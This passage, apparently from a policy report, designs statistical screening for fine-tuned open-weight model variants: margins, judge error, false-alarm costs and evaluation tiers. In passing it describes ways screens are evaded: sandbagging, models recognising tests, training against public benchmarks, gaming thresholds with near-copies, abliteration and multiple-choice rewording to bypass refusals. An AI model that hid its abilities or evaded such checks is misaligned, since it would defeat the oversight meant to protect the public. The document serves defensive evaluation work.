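A narrower margin requires more prompts. If parent and variant both have a true compliance rate of 5%, a platform needs about 300 prompts for an 80% chance of passing the variant at a margin of 5 points, and about 1,900 at a margin of 2 points. Pairing may reduce these numbers. With 200 prompts and no pairing, a margin below about 4.3 points rejects even a variant with exactly the parent's score. A platform could reasonably use a margin of 5 points where the base model contains little dangerous knowledge and 2 points where it contains a lot. It should measure the margin from the original base model, so that successive fine-tunes can't each raise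 compliance by another full margin.

An average can also stay within the margin while the model gets worse on the prompts that matter most. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a fine-tuned model can meet a limit on average safety loss and still do worse on a notable share of prompts. If the parent's 10 lapses all concern copyrighted lyrics and the variant's 10 all concern malware, both score 5%. The platform should also report compliance by type of harm and keep a list of the prompts whose answers changed.

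### How unstable the scores are

The interval in the worked example accounts only for random variation from sampling prompts and answers. Experiments have found other sources of variation that can be just as large.

#### Repeated training runs

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless instruction datasets. They did each run five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. A side experiment in which Llama trained on its own answers brought the total to 150 fine-tuned models. They gave each model 440 unsafe requests.

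In the most extreme case, the same data and method produced a Llama model that complied with 73% of requests with one seed and 82% with another. That 9-point gap is larger than the difference in the worked example. Fine-tuning on either dataset always raised compliance well above the base model's, though the size of the increase varied. Scores also varied when the team tested the same model five times, more so for fine-tuned models than for base models. Given the same prompt twice, one model scolded the user the first time and wrote xenophobic abuse the second.

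When Choi and colleagues repeatedly trained models to detect made-up answers, the average score cleared a pass mark of 0.70 in 27 of the 36 set-ups. But in 15 of those, more than one run in ten scored below 0.70. One set-up also passed all 59 runs on its original task but failed 20 of 29 when they trained it on dialogues instead.

A platform that screens an uploaded file is testing the weights that people will download, so it can ignore variation between training runs. A company that retrains a model for each customer has to account for that variation, either by screening every new version or by measuring how often its retraining method produces one that fails.

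#### Incoherent answers

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, using four training configurations for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave the resulting models 1,840 unsafe prompts from four sources and used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe content, to grade the answers.

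Training on multiple-choice science questions taught a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to answer with a single letter, even when asked for help with a crime. Llama Guard, which judged the answers, marked many of these letters as unsafe, and the model's measured rate of unsafe answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. The rate rose because the model had lost the ability to hold a conversation, rather than because it had become less safe.

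They recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here the small and old GPT-2, predicts a text. If that model gives the successive tokens of an answer probabilities q₁ to qₘ, the perplexity is (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ)^(−1/m), so fluent text scores low and gibberish scores high. A platform could use the parent model's answers to set a perplexity limit and have a person read a few of the answers that exceed it.

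*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) removes models with invalid outputs before comparing the rest. That makes sense in research, but if a platform dropped these variants from its queue, people could easily avoid screening. A model that answers only in letters may still be useful to an attacker. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite recent work showing that harmful requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions can systematically get around refusals. The platform should instead repeat the test in the format the variant was trained for.

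#### Choice of prompts and judge

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the choice of benchmark could reverse the result even when the models' answers were coherent. After training on school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave fewer unsafe answers than its parent on one set of prompts and more on another. The result also depended on the kind of judge. For the smallest Llama model, the rate of harmful answers often fell during training while the rate of compliance rose.

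*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures how much each part of a test contributes to the uncertainty in its score. Three AI judges marked 141 answers from four leading models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions to the judge contributed less than 0.5%. Conventional standard errors leave out most of this variance, and in Messing's safety and political examples they were 53–70% too small. Adding more test prompts doesn't fix the problem, because the same judge marks every answer.

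Wording sometimes does affect scores. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of how well models use software tools, reports that changing the format of a judge's prompt could shift scores by more than 5 points, though the effect depended on the judge and the model. Changing one judge's temperature moved its scores by at most 0.6 points.

Kaplan argues that a comparison avoids much of this trouble, because a judge's biases cancel if they are the same for parent and variant. This is mostly right, but misses and false alarms have different effects. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a judge by its true positive rate, TPR, and its false positive rate, FPR. With these,

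measured rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of compliant answers and wrongly flags 3% of refusals. Measured rates of 5% and 12% then correspond to true rates of about 2.3% and 10.3%. The false alarms cancel in the subtraction, but the judge's errors still shrink the difference from 8 points to 7. The measured rates also understate the relative increase, since true compliance more than quadrupled.

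The judge's errors don't cancel at all when it makes different mistakes on the two models, as Llama Guard did with the one-letter answers. A platform should check for incoherence first, then use at least two judges from different developers and have people read some of the answers the judges disagree on.

### What a screen misses

Screening questions are short, and the model answers them without tools. A coding variant might know no more about cyberattacks than its parent but be far better at carrying one out when it can run programs and correct its mistakes. Other abilities appear only when someone gives the model more attempts or trains it further. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as treating any one-time attempt to draw out a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound. This caution applies even more to a test that takes an hour. A low score on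 the risk-domain questions is evidence that a variant has gained little knowledge, but it doesn't show the limit of what a skilled person could do with the weights.

A screen made up of chat questions can also miss misbehaviour in other settings. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model that had learned to cheat during training became broadly misaligned. After further safety training on chat prompts, it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

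Some models can tell when someone is testing them. According to Kaplan, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's own questions 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test. The questions that looked most like tests showed at least as much change as the others, so recognition probably didn't distort his results. But he didn't study a model that deliberately hides its behaviour, and such a model could easily pass a screen with recognisable questions. Prompts adapted from real use are harder to recognise.

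A model may also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's framework deals with this either by finding a way to draw out the model's real ability or by assuming a cautious upper bound. For a variant, the parent's score without safeguards is a convenient bound. People can also cheat by training a variant to refuse the exact prompts in a public benchmark, so a platform should keep some of its prompts secret and replace them regularly.

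### Full evaluation or another screening test

The platform should go straight to a full evaluation when more screening is unlikely to explain a result away. The best example is a clear rise in hazardous knowledge, because a short test usually underestimates ability. The maker might have trained the variant on the test questions, but a full evaluation with new tasks would reveal that. If the measurement itself is in doubt, the platform should repeat the screen.

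| Screening result | Next step |
|---|---|
| Risk-domain score above the parent's, with the whole interval beyond the margin | Full evaluation |
| Risk-domain score far below the parent's, but general ability unchanged | Full evaluation for possible sandbagging; assume the parent's ability until then |
| Compliance above the parent's, with the whole interval beyond the margin | Full evaluation, unless someone has already tested the parent without safeguards and the variant has gained no ability |
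| Interval includes the margin | Repeat with more prompts |
| Many incoherent answers | Repeat in the variant's own format |
| Judges disagree about the result | Mark the same answers again with another judge and human readers |
| Parent's score has moved since the last session by more than chance allows | Check the settings and repeat both models |

A laboratory can act before it has a definite answer if the possible harm is serious enough. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, in its forthcoming Astra model. It made the announcement after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. A platform should likewise send a variant of a very capable model to full evaluation if repeating the screening test leaves the result unclear.

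The variant in the worked example needs a repeat test, because its interval of 1.6 to 12.4 points includes the 5-point margin. If the true difference is 7 points, putting the whole interval above 5 would take about 1,500 prompts, or about 800 if the platform compares the models prompt by prompt and they disagree as often as before. The platform should choose the number in advance and use new prompts. If it kept adding prompts and checking until a variant passed, it would clear some variants by luck.

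## Setting thresholds and counting the cost of false alarms

Whether a screening result justifies a full evaluation depends on the evaluation's cost and the harm it could prevent. A platform that estimates both can calculate the minimum probability of danger at which the evaluation is worth running.

### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that a variant is dangerous, L the loss that the platform would avert by catching it, and C the cost of a full evaluation. If the evaluation reliably tells dangerous variants from harmless ones, its expected benefit is p × L, so the platform should escalate when

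p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L.

With a cost of $50,000 and an avertable loss of $5 million, the threshold is 1%. Both figures are illustrative, and so are the variant counts, error rates and losses in the examples that follow.

Doctors have long had a similar rule. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for a doctor choosing whether to treat a patient, test first or do nothing. Below the "testing" threshold, the disease is too unlikely to justify a test. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat at once, because a test would be very unlikely to change the decision. A platform has an upper threshold too. If a page advertises that a variant of a very dangerous base model has lost its refusals, the platform can restrict the variant without spending $50,000 to confirm the claim.

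The cost is the easier of the two figures to estimate. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee at the government's AI testing centre at about $350,000 a year, so $50,000 buys roughly seven weeks of one person's work. That is enough only if evaluators can reuse much of the parent model's evaluation. If the evaluation cost $300,000, the low estimate for a limited audit, the threshold would be 6%. Computing costs also vary widely. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a comparison in which the choice of agent set-up changed the cost of identical tasks by a factor of 33.

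The avertable loss is much harder to pin down. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, start from the expected harm of each kind of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

They subtract the harm that would happen without AI and multiply the rest by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public online service and can be higher for open weights. For cyberattacks, they fill in the formula partly with their own illustrative values. For biological weapons, they conclude that there is too little evidence to support a number.

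So the estimate of L is least reliable where the potential harm is greatest, and the threshold depends heavily on it. California's SB 53 counts damage of more than $1 billion from a single incident as catastrophic. If catching a variant averted a loss of that size, the threshold for a $50,000 evaluation would be 1 in 20,000, and a platform would have to evaluate almost every variant. The formula can still be used in reverse, to work out the loss that a platform's threshold implies. A platform that pays $50,000 for an evaluation only when the probability of danger exceeds 1% is acting as if a dangerous variant costs society $5 million, and outsiders can ask whether the platform believes that figure.

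### When copies have already spread

If people have already copied a variant widely and the platform can prevent only a tenth of the loss, L falls to $500,000 and the threshold rises to 10%. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also lists whether a developer can reverse a deployment among the factors that affect when to assess a model.

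Canada's pandemic travel restrictions show how much the avertable share can vary. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* (McLaughlin, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) used virus genomes to estimate how many cases each measure prevented. The ban on flights from India averted about 700,000 diagnosed Delta cases, more than Canada actually had, though the true number could be as low as 69,000. The method assumes that infections kept out would have spread like those that got in. The restrictions on travellers from southern Africa averted only about 370 cases of BA.1, the first Omicron lineage to spread widely, or 0.06% of the total.

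Canada had acted much faster against Omicron, imposing those restrictions two days after South Africa's report, whereas it stopped flights from India 47 days after its first Delta sample. The difference was where the infections came from. Before the flight ban, 95% of the Delta lineages entering Canada came from India, but 72% of the BA.1 lineages came from the United States and only about 1% from Africa. *Investigation of an international water polo tournament in Czechia* found that Omicron had been circulating in Europe for several weeks before South Africa identified it. A platform should therefore ask how many copies of a variant are outside its control, as well as how old the variant is.

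Even a late evaluation helps defenders know what to prepare for and helps developers decide what to release next. If V is the value of this information when the variant turns out to be dangerous, the threshold becomes C/(L + V). If $500,000 of harm can still be averted and the information is worth another $500,000, the threshold falls from 10% to 5%.

V counts only if somebody would act on the result, for example by patching software or holding back a model. It also shrinks with repetition. Defenders may learn a great deal from the first evaluation of a stripped model, but they will learn almost nothing from the tenth evaluation of a near-copy. So when a family of variants has already spread, it makes sense to evaluate one strong representative and apply the result to the rest.

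### Why false alarms outnumber dangerous variants

Suppose that 10,000 new variants appear each month and 50 of them are dangerous. A signal based on public records has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so it flags 45 of the dangerous variants and 5% of the 9,950 harmless ones, which is about 498. The platform then gives the flagged variants a screening test with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the month looks like this:

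| Group | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new variants | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by the signal | 45 | About 498 | 8% |
| Flagged by the signal and the screening test | About 40 | About 10 | 80% |
| Flagged by the signal, then cleared by the screening test | About 5 | About 488 | 0.9% |
| Never flagged | 5 | About 9,452 | 0.05% |

The signal's positive predictive value is only 8%, because harmless variants are so common that even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. A dangerous variant is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely as a harmless one to set off the signal, so a flag raises the odds of danger from 1:199 to 18:199, or a probability of about 8%. For half the flags to be correct, a dangerous variant would have to be 199 times as likely to set off the signal, which at 90% sensitivity requires a specificity of about 99.5%. *The Likelihood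 Ratio Wall* (2026) uses the same reasoning to show that the rarity of violent crime limits the precision of scores meant to predict it.

People often mistake a test's sensitivity for the chance that a positive result is correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of mammograms with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At a cancer rate of 1%, only about 7% of women who test positive have the disease, yet even physicians make this mistake. Staff who see "90% sensitive" on a dashboard may do the same with a flagged model.

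China has run a warning system with error rates close to those in the example. Li, Lai and colleagues (2014), in *Hand, foot and mouth disease in China*, studied software that texted local health staff whenever a county's case count jumped. It caught 573 of 618 recorded outbreaks, a sensitivity of 92.7%, and its specificity was 95.0%. But it sent 106,005 warnings in two years, or about 185 for each outbreak it caught. Hand, foot and mouth disease is a common childhood illness, and more than 99.6% of cases are isolated, but a chance cluster of them can set off a warning.

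The Chinese system coped because checking a warning took little work. Local staff checked nearly 90% of the warnings within a day and judged that only 2,361 needed a field investigation, so about one investigation in four found an outbreak. The 92.7% may be too high because Li and colleagues could count only outbreaks that someone had reported.

In the example, a variant flagged by the signal has an 8% chance of being dangerous, well above the cost rule's 1% threshold for a full evaluation. Evaluating all 543 flagged variants would cost about $27 million a month, but using the second test to screen them first cuts that to about $2.5 million. The variants it clears still have a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, just below the threshold. Together, the two stages miss between 9 and 10 dangerous variants a month, about a fifth of the total.

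These predictive values hold only while 1 variant in 200 is dangerous. *Evaluation of Early Warning, Alert and Response System for Ebola Virus Disease*, a study of alerts in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, found that a smaller share of validated alerts met the definition of a suspected case as the epidemic waned. If a new tool made dangerous variants more common, a larger share of a platform's alerts would be correct, and the platform should then recalculate its threshold.

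### When the two tests make the same mistakes

Real tests may not err independently. A harmless model for teaching cybersecurity might trigger the signal because its model card lists exploit code, then fail the screening test because it answers questions about exploits. If many harmless variants resemble it, the screening test removes fewer false alarms than its specificity suggests.

| Errors among the variants | Dangerous variants caught | Harmless variants flagged | Positive predictive value |
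|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | About 40 | About 10 | 80% |
| Screening test wrongly flags 20% of the harmless variants that reach it | About 40 | About 100 | 29% |
| Errors overlap completely | 45 | 199 | 18% |

With complete overlap, the platform catches a few more dangerous variants, because the screening test now misses only those the signal had already missed. But false alarms rise twentyfold. The result is the same as if the platform had skipped the signal and screened all 10,000 variants.

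Shared misses do more damage when a platform escalates any variant that fails either test. If the errors are independent, both tests miss a dangerous variant 1% of the time, or one variant every two months. If both tests miss the same variants, five get through every month. A platform can avoid much of this overlap by choosing tests that rely on different evidence, such as lineage and behaviour. It should also measure the second test's false-alarm rate on variants that the first has flagged, since the rate among ordinary variants may be far lower.

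### When only 20 evaluations are possible

About 50 variants a month fail both tests. If the platform can evaluate only 20 of these and chooses them at random, it finds about 16 of the 50 dangerous variants and misses the other 34. The 30 flagged variants it doesn't evaluate join a queue that grows every month, while people keep copying them. Without the screening test, the platform would find fewer than two dangerous variants with the same 20 evaluations.

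Each evaluation now uses a place that could have gone to another variant with an 80% chance of being dangerous. Giving up that place adds about $4 million in expected harm, so the $50,000 price no longer determines the threshold. The platform should instead rank variants by p × L and evaluate them in that order. A variant with a 60% chance of causing a $10 million loss should come before one with an 80% chance of causing a $5 million loss.

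The same calculation strongly supports adding capacity, because evaluating the other 30 variants would cost $1.5 million a month and avert about $120 million of harm. On these assumptions, even 20 evaluations a month would cost $12 million a year. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for the federal government, had about $15 million for all its work in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Institute for Progress. The institute campaigns for more funding and estimates that the centre needs $84 million.

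### What false alarms cost, and who pays

The most visible cost of false alarms is evaluators' time. Full evaluations of the 10 harmless variants that reach this stage each month cost $500,000 in evaluator time, and evaluating 498 would cost about $25 million.

The makers of harmless variants pay through delay. If a wrongly flagged variant costs its maker F in lost sales or missed deadlines, the platform should escalate when p × L > C + (1 − p) × F, so the threshold becomes

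p > (C + F)/(L + F).

A delay that costs $20,000 raises the threshold from 1% to 1.4%, and one that costs $500,000 raises it to 10%. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* lists costs for a medical example: 95 for a missed disease, 15 for a treated one and 5 for an unneeded intervention. A doctor using those costs would intervene when the risk exceeded 5/(5 + (95 − 15)), or about 6%.

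The same delay is harder on a small developer. A company with a legal department can wait a month for clearance, but a hobbyist will probably give up. If the platform pays for the evaluation, small developers have less reason to leave, but the platform has a financial reason to set the threshold too high. A levy on large developers or public funding would weaken both incentives.

#### Lost trust

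Frequent false alarms also change how people respond to later alarms. *Integrating Novel Data Streams to Support Biosurveillance in Commercial Livestock Production Systems* warns that low thresholds tire users, drain resources and reduce confidence in a system, while high thresholds delay detection. It adds that watching several data streams tends to produce more false alerts in total. Li and colleagues wanted simpler checks because so many false warnings were hurting health workers' morale.

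Requiring several signals to agree can reduce false alarms. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems*, a study of COVID-19 in the United States, reports 617 false alarms from a simple method and 110 from one that combined several data sources. A platform that copied this approach would have to check how many additional dangerous model variants it missed as a result.

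Users may also discount a warning they don't trust. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* cites a finding that a risk score for defendants awaiting trial barely changed how many people courts detained, and suggests that judges may have sensed how little information a "high-risk" flag carried. That is only one possible explanation, but if only 8% of a platform's flags are correct, it should expect its reviewers to start approving flagged variants without much scrutiny.

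#### Publishers who hide lineage

The most damaging effect of false alarms may be that publishers stop telling the truth. The travel bans that followed South Africa's report of Omicron are a warning from public health. In a comment for *The Lancet*, republished by the South African Medical Research Council (SAMRC), Mendelson, Venter and colleagues cited a survey of tourism businesses. The 603 businesses that answered a question on cancellations reported about 1.5 million cancellations in the first 48 hours, and 390 businesses reported lost revenue totalling 940 million rand, roughly £43 million. According to IATA, the airlines' trade association, airline refunds exceeded ticket sales for international travel for a few days in early December.

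The South African government said in DIRCO's *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021) that the travel bans amounted to "punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". WHO's regional director for Africa said other countries had to support those that share data openly, or important data would not arrive in time.

Omicron was a real threat, so this case shows that even a correct alarm can harm whoever raises it. Mendelson and colleagues feared that countries would share less in future, but they didn't measure any such effect.

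There is some evidence that fear of consequences discourages reporting. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 field epidemiologists and interviewed 16 of them for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*. Worries about economic damage and reputation deterred reporting, but the barrier that most respondents rated as high-impact was a lack of staff. The respondents were volunteers, so the survey can't show how common the problem is.

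In *Assessment of Community Event–Based Surveillance for Ebola Virus Disease, Sierra Leone, 2015*, Ratnayake, Crowe and colleagues (2016) counted 12,126 alerts from village surveillance, of which 287 met the case definitions and 16 were confirmed cases. Only 14% of the alerts concerned sick people, and most of the rest concerned deaths. Ratnayake and colleagues suspect that the village monitors feared their neighbours' reaction if they reported someone who turned out not to have Ebola.

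Model publishers may respond in the same way, though this is an inference from public health. An honest publisher who names a powerful parent and then waits a month for clearance has a reason to leave the field blank next time. If enough publishers did this to lower the signal's sensitivity from 90% to 60%, the two tests would catch 27 dangerous variants a month instead of about 40. At $5 million each, the extra misses would cost about $68 million, far more than the evaluators' wasted time costs. False alarms can therefore make later detection worse, which is the best reason to limit them.

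Rewards can encourage disclosure. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani point out in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (2014) that a country that reports an outbreak may face trade and travel restrictions but may also receive vaccines and medical help. A platform could similarly offer faster clearance to publishers who declare their models' lineage, and avoid publicly labelling a variant as dangerous until a full evaluation confirms it.

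### What a miss costs

A missed open-weight variant may cause harm indefinitely because nobody can recall the copies, whereas a false alarm usually ends when the evaluators clear the variant. In the example, the 9 or 10 dangerous variants missed each month cost about $48 million, while evaluating the 10 harmless ones costs $500,000. Even if each false alarm also cost the variant's maker $500,000, the total cost of false alarms would be only $5.5 million.

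This argument supports a low threshold and testing before publication, while the platform can still prevent the whole loss. It is less persuasive for a model that a company offers only through an online service, because the company can withdraw a bad version and limit the damage.

The harm from a miss also determines how much testing it takes to clear a variant. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a regulator that regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and begins with even odds that the model is unsafe. To justify release, an acceptable model must be at least 100 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass the test without a failure. If an unsafe model misbehaves on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, the test needs 915 independent prompts. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it needs 92,097.

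Some misbehaviour is rarer still, and Kaur concludes that below a certain rate no test of affordable size can give this assurance, and that regulators should ask for other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. Kaur also calculates that a skilled attack that nearly always succeeds against unsafe models and rarely against safe ones can give as much information as thousands of fixed prompts. For the most dangerous base models, a few expert attacks may therefore be a better use of money than a longer automated test.

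### Fixed thresholds, capacity limits and expert judgement

A fixed threshold treats every publisher alike and lets outsiders check whether the platform followed its own rule. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists several such thresholds from AI companies' frameworks. Magic, a coding-model developer, set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of an attack. Meta's refers to software flaws that would take a team of human experts an average of a month or more to find. OpenAI proposed a threshold at which a model more than doubled an operator's productivity, but later dropped it for unknown reasons.

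Anterola and colleagues argue for shared minimum thresholds, because a company whose rivals use looser ones comes under pressure to relax its own. But a threshold can go out of date, because the right one changes when evaluations become cheaper, dangerous variants become more common or copies spread faster.

A platform can instead evaluate the 20 highest-ranked variants each month, whatever their scores. It then uses all its capacity and never builds up a queue. But it might evaluate a variant in a quiet month that it would skip in a busy one. If the number of dangerous variants doubled, the platform would still report 20 evaluations, so that figure would not reveal the increase. Someone could also push a dangerous variant down the list by uploading a hundred harmless ones that rank higher.

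Experts can notice dangers that the rules don't cover. But they are slow, their judgments are hard for outsiders to check, and they are prone to the same base-rate errors as the physicians in the mammogram example. The Chinese warning system divided the work sensibly. Senior epidemiologists and statisticians chose the numerical threshold, software applied it every day, and local staff judged each warning.

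A platform could combine all three. It would have to evaluate any variant above a fixed level of expected harm, even if that meant hiring outside help. It would give its remaining evaluation slots to other variants in order of rank. Its experts could move any variant up the ranking, but would have to record their reasons for moving one down. Each month it would publish how many variants exceeded the fixed level and how many were still waiting, so that a shortage of evaluators didn't raise the threshold in practice without anyone noticing.

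### Random audits of variants that passed

To estimate how many dangerous variants it misses, a platform has to evaluate some that passed, chosen at random.

Simple random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. Of the roughly 9,460 variants that the signal never flags each month, only 5 are dangerous. If the platform spent a year's capacity, 240 evaluations, on a random sample of these unflagged variants, it would have an 88% chance of finding no dangerous ones. The platform would learn little from that result, because the 95% upper bound on the share of dangerous variants would still be about 1.25%, or nearly 120 a month.

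The platform will learn faster by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Of the variants that the signal flagged and the screening test cleared, 0.9% are dangerous, so 240 audits there have an 89% chance of finding at least one. Those audits cover about 1 in 25 of the 5,900 variants cleared in a year, so each dangerous variant they find counts as about 25 misses. If they find 2, the best estimate is 50 misses. If the platform evaluated every variant that failed both tests, it would catch about 490 dangerous ones a year, and the screening test's estimated sensitivity would be 490/540, or 91%. Without the weighting, the estimate would be 490/492, or more than 99%.

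*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) tests this kind of correction on simulated medical records. In its two-phase version, researchers first check a small random sample of the patients whom an algorithm did not flag, then use the results to plan how to sample the rest, in five groups ranked by predicted risk. The method assumes random sampling within each group. An auditor who picks model variants that look suspicious may find more of the dangerous ones, but can't use them to calculate the miss rate this way.

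Even a good design may leave a lot of uncertainty. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used human reviewers to check an automated scanner that looks for rule violations in records of AI agents. The researchers aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each benchmark, but they struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the scanner's sensitivity had wide margins of error. A platform should therefore publish the range as well as the estimate, and combine results over several months or with other platforms. It should also keep auditing the never-flagged group at a low rate, because cases the signal misses would not show up anywhere else.

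### Variants built to pass

Publishing a threshold helps honest makers, who can test their variants and fix them before uploading. The threshold works as intended if a maker adds safety training until the variant really does refuse more harmful requests. But a maker can also stop just short of the limit on every measure, so a platform with a margin of 5 percentage points should expect some variants at 4.9.

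The maker can also rely on luck, since scores vary from one run to the next. If a dangerous variant has a 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten slightly altered copies will pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰). To prevent this, the platform can compare the weights of new uploads with those of recent failures and treat near-copies as the same variant, so that a failure counts against all of them.

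A platform can publish what it measures, the threshold and the consequences of crossing it while keeping its test prompts secret. Makers then know the standard but can't rehearse the test. Kaur would leave secret prompts to independent bodies.

The distribution of scores may reveal manipulation. If 60 variants score within one percentage point below the threshold and only 20 within one point above it, makers are probably adjusting their variants to pass. Many of the 60 may have improved honestly, so the platform should test a sample of them with new prompts before drawing conclusions.

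The platform can also discourage makers from aiming just below the threshold by giving variants under it some chance of a full evaluation, such as 1% for low scores and 20% for scores just under the threshold. A maker who aimed for 4.9 would then still face a 20% chance of a full evaluation. These evaluations would also help the platform estimate how many dangerous variants it misses, but it would have to record the probabilities to weight the results correctly.

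## What each tier requires, with five variants worked through

The signals, screening tests and thresholds form a proposed scheme with four tiers: recorded, watched, screened and fully evaluated. No regulator or platform uses it yet. Its numerical limits are starting values that a host should adjust once it knows how many variants each limit catches. H is the potential-harm score from the ranking formula, and priority is H multiplied by reach.

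| | Recorded | Watched | Screened | Fully evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Any upload, or any version a developer releases | H of 3 or more; 100,000 downloads in 30 days; or an unconfirmed report of misuse | H of 7 or more; priority of 20 or more; training in a risk domain on a base model rated 7 or more; a developer's update with new training or tools; or random choice | Dangerous ability clearly above the reference model's; refusals clearly weaker or deliberately removed, if the base model has no current worst-case test; a confirmed report of serious harm; or random choice |
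| Evidence and confidence | File fingerprint and lineage; no judgement of risk | The record alone; low confidence is enough | The record, checked against the weights; low confidence is enough | A 95% interval wholly beyond the margin, or a second source for a report; moderate confidence |
| Who is responsible | Host, or the developer of a closed model | Host or developer | Host or developer | A public institute or an evaluator it approves; for a closed model, the developer with independent evaluators |
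| Deadline | One day after upload | Seven days, then a weekly update | Before publication if H is 7 or more or the variant is a developer's own update; otherwise 14 days | 30 days, with one extension of 30; before release for a developer's own update |
| Consequences | None for the publisher | Host adds up downloads across copies and asks for missing facts; no public label | Host holds back a variant with H of 7 or more; others stay available | Host pauses downloads until the evaluators report |
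| Way out | None, because the record outlasts the file | Better evidence lowers H below 3, the host rejects the report, or downloads stay under 100,000 for six months | Results within the margins send it down; an unclear result means one repeat, then a full evaluation if the base model is rated 7 or more | A finding that clears the variant, attaches conditions or removes it |

A full evaluation must also satisfy the cost rule, unless it is a random audit.

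A host needs more confidence before taking an action whose consequences are harder to undo. Holding a file back for two weeks does most publishers little harm, so a suspicious record is enough to justify it. Removing a variant permanently should require at least moderate confidence and two kinds of evidence, such as a test with tools and an attack by human experts.

The 30-day deadline is tight but realistic. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, is dated 8 July, 22 days after the Chinese developer Z.ai published the model's weights. It also quotes a stock-market value from 17 July, so the final version took at least a month. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, as any evaluator can do with an open model, but it left the model's trained refusals in place. A full evaluation under this scheme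 would also test the model without them, so the deadline allows an extension.

### What anyone can do after a bad result

The developer of a closed model can retrain it, add filters, take away a tool or withdraw it, sometimes completely. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

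Nobody can shut down a model once its weights are published. The remaining options are to work through hosting platforms and the companies that run models for customers, warn defenders, and influence the developer's next release.

#### Hosting platforms

Hugging Face already has the powers that the scheme needs. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) let it remove content at its sole discretion if it has a concern. The *Hugging Face Content Policy*, in ConductAtlas' archived copy from August 2026, lists removing content, disabling access to it, and suspending or closing accounts. The policy also lists "unranking" content, a step short of removal.

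Hugging Face has used these powers unevenly. Its policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in early October it took down a copy of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. Abliteration is a technique for removing refusals. The same creator still offers another GLM-5.3 copy without refusals, although users must accept conditions before downloading it. A different publisher's copy also remains available, even though its page describes it as built for offensive cybersecurity. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only one.

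A rule about what a model was designed for requires the host to judge intent, and a publisher can reword a page in a minute. GitHub has a similar difficulty. For sexual material involving minors, extremist propaganda and sexual images of people without their consent, GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* tells reviewers to consider a project's configuration, marketing, documentation and links. For cyberattacks, the *Acceptable Use Policies* ban direct support for unlawful attacks that are causing technical harm, but allow dual-use projects. A general-purpose model without refusals would probably be allowed. The draft scheme avoids much of this problem because it relies on measured ability and compliance.

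Rules also need staff to enforce them. A European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, and that only 3% of tools had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

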